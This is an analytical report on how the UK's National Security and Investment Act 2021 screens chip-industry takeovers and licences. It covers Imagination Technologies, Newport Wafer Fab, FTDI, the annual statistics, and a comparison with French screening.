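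Ministers could therefore call in an ordinary chip licence, but they may never hear of it. The duty to notify covers only acquisitions of companies and other entities, although ministers have the power to extend it to assets. HCR Law's flowchart wrongly includes purchases of assets in the 17 sectors. Even after a call-in, the remedy may come too late. Outside the UK, a final order can control the conduct only of British nationals, UK residents, UK-registered bodies, and people or firms doing business in the UK. It could stop Imagination from sending more code, but it might not bind a customer in China that already had the code and knew how to use it.

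The Act's asset rules might not have covered the transfer to engineers in China that Black says China Reform requested in Beijing. If those engineers had worked for Imagination, no outsider would necessarily have gained a right to anything. Laying off the British engineers would not have been a trigger event. Conditions on the 2017 purchase would have given much better protection.

Black gave MPs another example in 2026. One company licenses a graphics processor to a customer for consumer electronics, and a separate company sells design services to the same customer to adapt the processor for military surveillance and targeting. Each deal is legal, but together they give the customer a military chip. He concluded that the law should address what people intend, because anyone can design around fixed rules. This is a stronger objection to export controls, which rely heavily on lists of controlled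 items, than to the Act. Ministers assessing a licence under the Act can consider the customer's purpose and the other deals around it, but they have to know that those deals exist.

Export controls cover some of what the Act misses by requiring permission before controlled technology leaves the country, but they had little effect at Imagination in its early years under Canyon Bridge. Bingham told the Foreign Affairs Committee that, with "one very small exception", the company's licences had not needed export approval because they were for consumer products such as phones and tablets. Aline Doussin, a trade lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told the Business and Trade Committee that the United States also controls the release of sensitive technology to certain foreign nationals on its own soil, known as a deemed export, but that British rules would not necessarily do so. Training a visiting engineer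 in Hertfordshire could therefore be harder to control than emailing the same material to Beijing.

The controls have since become more important to the company. Ingham reports that its latest accounts list existing export restrictions as a business risk. The government has again revised its lists of military and dual-use items, in regulations due to take effect on 1 December 2026, according to a notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

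UK-China Transparency alleged in a December 2024 report, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *UK chipmaker Imagination Technologies up for sale*, that the owners had allowed core Imagination technology to pass to three Chinese chip firms, Moore Threads, Innosilicon and Biren Technology. Black told MPs that the group's researcher Sam Dunning had found people who took part in a full transfer of technology and knowledge soon after Black's dismissal. Imagination denies wrongdoing and says that it has always complied with the rules, and that it would make no sense to sell its core expertise and let customers build their own GPUs.

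The company's commercial argument is fair for a normal owner, who would destroy the value of its own investment by transferring the technology. It is less convincing if the investors wanted the technology in China for other reasons, as the critics suspect. Sir Hossein Yassaie thought in May 2020 that there had probably been no transfer by then, so the dispute is mainly about what happened later. No court or regulator appears to have decided it.

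The Act may already be of little use here. Ministers cannot call in a licence signed before 12 November 2020. For one signed between that date and 4 January 2022, when the Act came fully into force, they have until early January 2027 at the latest. But they must also call it in within six months of learning of the particular event. If they learned enough from the December 2024 report, that period ended in mid-2025.

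### What the Act can reach now

The Act does not apply to acquisitions completed before 12 November 2020, the day after the government introduced the Bill, according to the official guidance copied in govdiff's *National Security and Investment Act guidance on acquisitions* (2023). Canyon Bridge had completed its purchase three years earlier. The Act would not have covered China Reform's board nominations either, because China Reform withdrew them seven months before the start date and nobody gained any control. Sam Goodman of the China Strategic Risks Institute, a research group, complained to the Business and Trade Committee that the five-year limit leaves many older investments beyond review, and pointed to New Zealand, whose law has no such limit. Removing the limit would not bring Canyon Bridge's purchase under the Act unless Parliament also moved the start date. If China Reform tried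 again to place directors on the board, ministers could consider a call-in on the grounds discussed above.

A sale would bring the whole company under review. Anyone buying more than 25% of Imagination today would need approval first, even a British company, because the Act applies regardless of the buyer's nationality. Tom's Hardware reports that Canyon Bridge hired the investment bank Lazard to find a buyer, hoping to recover its purchase price. It abandoned the process in the summer of 2025, citing "poor market conditions".

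Imagination says it is not actively considering a sale, but its finances could force a change of ownership. In accounts reported in October 2026, the company warned of "material uncertainty" over its future. Ingham reports that it lacked the cash to meet the minimum required by a $100 million loan from Fortress, an American investment firm. Canyon Bridge has put in another $37 million this year. The company says trading has improved and it has signed a long-term deal that should bring in significant royalties from consumer devices. Its directors are confident they can find more money if they need it.

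How the Act applied would depend on where that money came from. Fortress can convert its loan into shares, but it would need approval before a conversion took its stake above 25%. If the existing investors put more money in through Canyon Bridge, which already owns the whole company, they would probably cross no threshold and need no approval. If Imagination ran short of cash and sold its designs and source code separately from the company, the buyer would not have to notify anyone, though ministers could still call in the sale if they found out in time.

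## How chip takeovers have been screened since 2022

Between January 2022 and March 2025, ministers used the Act to block or unwind six deals. Five involved chip technology and a buyer that was Chinese, Chinese-owned or based in Hong Kong. In the sixth, ministers forced LetterOne, an investment firm founded by Russian billionaires, to sell the broadband company Upp. Ministers had never blocked a chip deal under the previous rules.

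### Newport Wafer Fab

Newport Wafer Fab, in South Wales, was one of Britain's largest chip factories. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, was already its second-largest shareholder when it bought the rest in July 2021, according to Linklaters' *Foreign investment in semiconductors*. ITV News' *MPs call for urgent review into Chinese takeover of Welsh microchip factory* (2021) put the price at £63 million and reported that the Welsh Government had welcomed the deal for securing 400 jobs.

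Parliament had passed the Act by then, but its powers were not yet in force. The Welsh Secretary said ministers were "satisfied" by the security checks. On 7 July the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, said he had asked the National Security Adviser, Sir Stephen Lovegrove, to review the purchase. In a letter six days later, Tugendhat (2021) reminded him that the Act made the Investment Security Unit, the team of officials that handles cases, responsible for such assessments.

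The next day the Foreign Affairs Committee, chaired by Tom Tugendhat, published *Sovereignty for sale* (2021), the final report of the inquiry it had opened over Imagination. The committee asked ministers to call in the Newport deal urgently and impose safeguards, and said that failing to assess it would suggest they were putting short-term commercial interests first. The government denied this in its reply, printed in the committee's *Government response to the Committee's Third Report* (2021), and said that Lovegrove's review was under way and that ministers could call in past deals from January 2022.

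Ron Black tried to offer an alternative. He told the Business and Trade Committee in 2026 that a group had asked him to help it buy the factory, and that they had put together a £300 million fund. He thought the plant's main value was the roughly 200 people who knew how to run it, and he feared their knowledge would go to China.

Nine months after Johnson's announcement, it was unclear whether the review had taken place. The news site Politico reported on 1 April 2022 that Lovegrove had found too few security concerns to block the sale. The government and Nexperia denied that anyone had approved the sale, according to Radio Free Asia's *Concerns grow over sale of UK's largest semiconductor plant to Chinese company*. Four days later, the Foreign Affairs Committee said in a follow-up report that the review had "not begun", as quoted in ITV News' *Concerns review into Chinese takeover of Newport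 firm* (2022). That November, the Labour peer Lord Lennie was still asking which account was true (Parallel Parliament, 2022).

Kwasi Kwarteng, the Business Secretary, called in the purchase on 25 May 2022. Because ministers had known of the deal before the Act came into force, they had only until early July to call it in. According to Holland & Knight (2022), the Financial Times had reported about a week earlier that officials would warn Kwarteng that the sale could undermine Britain's chip industry.

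On 16 November 2022 Grant Shapps, the Business Secretary, ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the company, the share it had bought in 2021. He gave two reasons. The first was that the site, which was producing ordinary silicon chips, might return to work on compound semiconductors, and the know-how could then pass to Nexperia. Compound semiconductors combine several elements and can outperform plain silicon in some uses. The second was that the site gave its owner access to expertise in the surrounding cluster of chip companies, and this connection might exclude those companies from future national security projects.

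Nexperia went to court, but sold the factory before a judge ruled. The American chipmaker Vishay agreed in November 2023 to buy it for $177 million, about double the reported price in 2021, though Nexperia had also invested in the plant. The purchase was completed in March 2024. Vishay also needed approval, and the UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) include an order attaching conditions to the purchase of Neptune 6, the factory's holding company, by Siliconix, a Vishay subsidiary.

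Nexperia had controlled the factory for more than two and a half years by then, and a forced sale could not take back anything the company had learned. Nexperia also kept a plant in Manchester. Sam Goodman of the China Strategic Risks Institute told the Business and Trade Committee that the Dutch government had accused Wingtech of transferring technology from that site. The government cannot use the Act to undo Wingtech's ownership of the Manchester plant, because Wingtech bought Nexperia before November 2020.

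### The other chip cases

Ministers blocked three smaller deals in 2022 and ordered another sale in 2024.

| Asset | Buyer | Risk stated by ministers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, University of Manchester sensors that process images on the chip | Beijing Infinite Vision Technology | The technology could help build defence or technological capabilities that threaten the UK | Blocked, July 2022 |
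| Pulsic, a Bristol maker of chip-design software | Super Orange HK, Hong Kong | The software could help build advanced chips for military supply chains, or add hidden features to designs | Blocked, August 2022 |
| HiLight Research, a designer of chips for optical communications | SiLight (Shanghai) Semiconductor | The buyer could use the technology and know-how to build capabilities that threaten the UK | Blocked, December 2022 |
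| FTDI, a Glasgow-registered designer of USB chips | Five Chinese funds, through a British holding company | The technology could serve hostile ends, and the owner could disrupt infrastructure that uses the products | Ordered to sell 80.2%, November 2024 |

The Manchester case is the most relevant to Imagination's licensing business because it involved a licence rather than the purchase of a company. Ministers used the Act's asset rules to block the licence and the know-how that went with it. In the first three cases, they also acted before the buyer took control, which is by far the best time to prevent technology transfer.

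FTDI was a harder case. The funds bought their stake on 7 December 2021, four weeks before the Act came into force. Their general partner was JAC Capital, a private equity firm backed by the Chinese state, so the structure was similar to Canyon Bridge's. Caixin's *Chinese Consortium Forced to Sell U.K. Chipmaker FTDI in National Security Crackdown* (2026) puts the price at $414 million and FTDI's share of the market for chips that link USB to other connections at around 20%.

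Officials could have found the deal about six months earlier. According to the High Court's judgment in *FTDI Holding Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), they began looking at FTDI in 2022 because they had heard a different Chinese company, Electric Connector Technology, was investing in it. In November they asked FTDI to list its shareholders before and after that investment. FTDI replied first that the investment was still under negotiation, and later that it had fallen through. Officials closed the case, apparently without learning that Chinese funds already owned 80% of the company.

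The unit's director learned of the possible purchase on 23 May 2023. Sir Oliver Dowden, who had intervened over Imagination in 2020 and was now Deputy Prime Minister, called in the purchase on 22 November. If the six-month limit ran from the day the director learned of it, that was the last day allowed.

The buyer asked the High Court to quash the order to sell, but lost on 25 July 2025. The Act requires ministers to give a call-in notice to the acquirer, but officials had sent this one only to FTDI and asked it to pass the notice on. Zar explains in *Procedural flaw under the National Security and Investment Act regime* that the court accepted there had been a procedural flaw but upheld the order. In *UK court confirms high bar to challenging government's FDI decisions*, Paul, Weiss takes the ruling as a sign that such challenges will rarely succeed.

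The sale took much longer. City AM's *Chinese-owned UK chipmaker still awaiting sale after government order* reported that the funds still owned FTDI more than a year after the order, and Caixin gave the deadline as 7 February 2026. Willow Vision has since sought to buy the same 80.2% stake. The UK government's *Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2026) announced a final order on that purchase from 1 July 2026, apparently approving it with conditions. By then the Chinese funds had held their stake for about four and a half years.

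Ministers have also let Chinese buyers take over British chip companies. Press reports in August 2022 said they had cleared the sale of Flusso, a Cambridge designer of flow sensors, to a Chinese buyer. No official notice confirms this, because the government publishes final orders but not individual clearances. The published chip cases are therefore a misleading sample, because they omit every deal allowed without conditions.

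Two other orders deal with problems that came up at Imagination. One covers Delin Ventures' purchase of a further 48.9% of Agile Analog, which, like Imagination, licenses chip IP. Ministers had almost stopped banning deals by then, so they probably imposed conditions on this one. The other covers a United Arab Emirates investor's purchase of a 12.93% stake in Paragraf, which makes graphene electronics. The stake is well below 25%, so the case probably rested on material influence, the test ministers would have needed for China Reform's board nominations.

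### The figures since 2022

The government received a record 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026. Of these, 1,135 were mandatory, 147 were voluntary and 42 were applications to validate deals that the parties had completed without approval. Charles Russell Speechlys' *The National Security and Investment Act, Five Years On* sets out the trend over the Act's four full reporting years.

| Year to March | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
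|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 865 | 906 | 1,143 | 1,324 |
| Call-ins | 65 | 41 | 56 | 60 |
| Share of call-ins with a Chinese-linked buyer | 42% | 41% | 32% | 30% |
| Final orders | 15 | 5 | 17 | 9 |
| Final orders with a Chinese-linked buyer | 8 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

Under the old regime, ministers intervened in about a dozen mergers on national security grounds between 2003 and November 2020, most of them in defence and aerospace. They intervened in a few more before the Act replaced that regime, including Nvidia's bid for Arm, which the companies abandoned in February 2022. An intervention notice was roughly equivalent to a call-in under the Act, so ministers now open about five times as many investigations in one year as they did in those 17 years.

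The government rarely blocks a deal it has called in. In the latest year it made decisions on 53 called-in deals, clearing 44 without an order, imposing conditions on eight and blocking one. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026) suggests that the fall in China's share of call-ins may reflect weaker Chinese interest in British companies, and not necessarily a more lenient government. It also notes that the count of final orders excludes deals that the parties abandoned before the government issued an order.

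The figures for chips are less clear. Baker McKenzie's breakdown of the nine orders includes none in computing hardware, the sector that covers Imagination. Five orders were in advanced materials, which includes semiconductors, so some of those may have involved chip companies. Computing hardware had at least one call-in, because Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) lists synthetic biology as the only one of the 17 sectors without any. The planned semiconductors sector should make future figures clearer.

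### Proportionality and country of origin

Ministers say the regime is proportionate. In the foreword to the Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), the minister calls the report's statistics "testament to a system that is working". *It's that time of the year again* (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) quotes a promise in the following year's foreword to protect security in a "predictable and proportionate way". The best evidence for the ministers' claim is that 95.6% of the notified deals reviewed in the latest year went through without a call-in.

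The claim that a buyer's origin does not matter is harder to assess. Clifford Chance points out that British-linked buyers accounted for more call-ins and final orders than any others. But they also accounted for 72% of the 1,242 notifications the government accepted. Chinese-linked buyers accounted for about 2%, or roughly 25 notifications, yet 18 Chinese-linked deals were called in. Even allowing for rounding and for call-ins of deals nobody notified, a Chinese-linked deal probably had about an even chance or higher of a full assessment, compared with about one in 30 for a British-linked deal.

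The British total also includes some buyers with foreign backing, because one buyer can count under several countries. FTDI's owner was a British company backed by Chinese funds. A high count of British buyers is therefore weak evidence that ministers ignore nationality.

The regime uses the same procedure for every country, but ministers seem to regard some countries as riskier than others. They could fairly answer that they judge risk, and that a buyer linked to the Chinese state often presents more of it. They also clear most of the Chinese-linked deals they call in. Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) puts China's share of the 44 cases closed without an order at 32%, or about 14. The parties withdrew in one of those, leaving about 13 clearances compared with three orders.

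Goodman would drop the Act's formal neutrality between countries. He told the Business and Trade Committee that allies found the process frustrating, and he suggested a faster route for trusted countries, as CFIUS, the US screening committee, has. He also wanted investment from Hong Kong treated like investment from mainland China. In 2021, the Foreign Affairs Committee had instead supported judging each case individually, with no rules for particular countries.

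### The comparison with France

Aline Doussin, a trade lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told the Business and Trade Committee that France attached conditions to almost 50% of clearances, compared with 4% or 5% in Britain. Her British figure appears to be the call-in rate, which was 4.5% in 2024–25 and 4.4% in 2025–26. Conditional approvals were much rarer, with 16 in 2024–25 (about 1.5% of the notified deals that officials reviewed) and eight in 2025–26 (about 0.7%).

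Her French figure is about right, but it has a different base. In 2023, the French Treasury recorded 309 filings and 135 authorisations, and 44% of the authorisations carried conditions. Many of the other filings fell outside the screening rules. Conditions applied to about 19% of all filings. In Britain, ministers imposed conditions on 31% of the called-in deals they decided in 2024–25, and on 15% the next year. These British rates are probably a fairer comparison with the French rate for authorisations, though still a rough one.

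Even perfectly matched rates would not measure how rigorous each country's screening is. France screens foreign investors, while Britain also requires notification from British buyers and for many reorganisations within a single company, which add low-risk cases to the total. A strict regime may also impose conditions at a low rate because it deters risky buyers or leads them to withdraw. Conditions may range from a reporting duty to a ban on moving technology abroad, so their number is a poor measure of how much they protect.

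### Cost, delay and secrecy

Investors and their lawyers mostly complain that the regime catches too much and takes too long. Mitchell and colleagues count almost four times as many notifications in the UK as in Germany. In 2025–26, officials took an average of 11 working days to accept a mandatory notification as complete, up from seven, and the 30-day review period starts only after that. Clifford Chance puts the median time from notification to final order at 122 working days, or nearly six months.

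The minister responsible has acknowledged the delays and promised to reduce them. The planned exemptions for some internal reorganisations should help by letting officials spend more time on real changes of ownership. But Mitchell and colleagues note that the government expects its changes to the sector definitions to have little effect on the number of notifications.

A forced sale can cost an investor much more than a delay. The Court of Appeal rejected LetterOne's argument that it should receive full compensation for having to sell Upp. CMS's *UK Court of Appeal rules no right to full compensation* concludes that investors bear the risk of large losses in such cases. Nexperia's sale to Vishay suggests that the loss need not be large if there is a willing buyer.

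The government also publishes little of the reasoning behind its decisions. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) criticises the annual report for not explaining which concerns led to call-ins or what conditions ministers imposed. The published notices of final orders give more detail, but often only a sentence or two on the risk. Special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who can examine secret evidence that the company cannot see, took part in the FTDI case.

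Doussin partly defended the British system, saying that Britain publishes its final orders while most other countries never publish their decisions. Some secrecy is also unavoidable when the evidence comes from intelligence. But the annual report could still group past cases by type of risk, which would help a chip company judge its position without exposing any source.

### Follow-up

The Business and Trade Committee found in November 2025 that Britain's economic security defences were inadequate. Its inquiry covered supply chains, critical minerals and cyberattacks on retailers as well as investment, so the finding was not mainly about takeover screening. Ministers had argued earlier that year that new industrial and national security strategies supported the Act. According to Beyond the Vote, a site that summarises parliamentary inquiries, the government replied in January 2026, and the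 committee's chair, Liam Byrne, called the refusal to adopt a strategic framework a "fundamental" fault.

Black's complaint about poor follow-up was more specific, but he based it mainly on his time at Imagination, before the Act was in force, and he admitted he had not read the final version of the law. Officials have since become more active. They called in six deals in 2025–26 that nobody had notified, and Baker McKenzie reports that three ended in final orders.

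Officials missed Chinese funds' purchase of FTDI while they were asking the company about its shareholders. They identified 60 potential offences of completing a deal without the required approval in 2024–25 and 42 in 2025–26, but imposed no penalties in either year. Instead, they asked the companies for assurances, which may be reasonable for paperwork errors but does little to deter careless buyers.

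Checking compliance matters most after a conditional approval. Katten lists information-security controls and limits on transferring intellectual property among the typical conditions, and a company could breach either without a visible change of ownership. Little can be learned from the published statistics about how closely officials check.

In July 2021 the Foreign Affairs Committee asked the government to watch for changes to a company's board or ownership model after a deal closed, and to intervene if necessary. That would have covered what happened at Imagination in 2020. The government agreed to monitor the market for worrying deals, but its reply did not mention boards.
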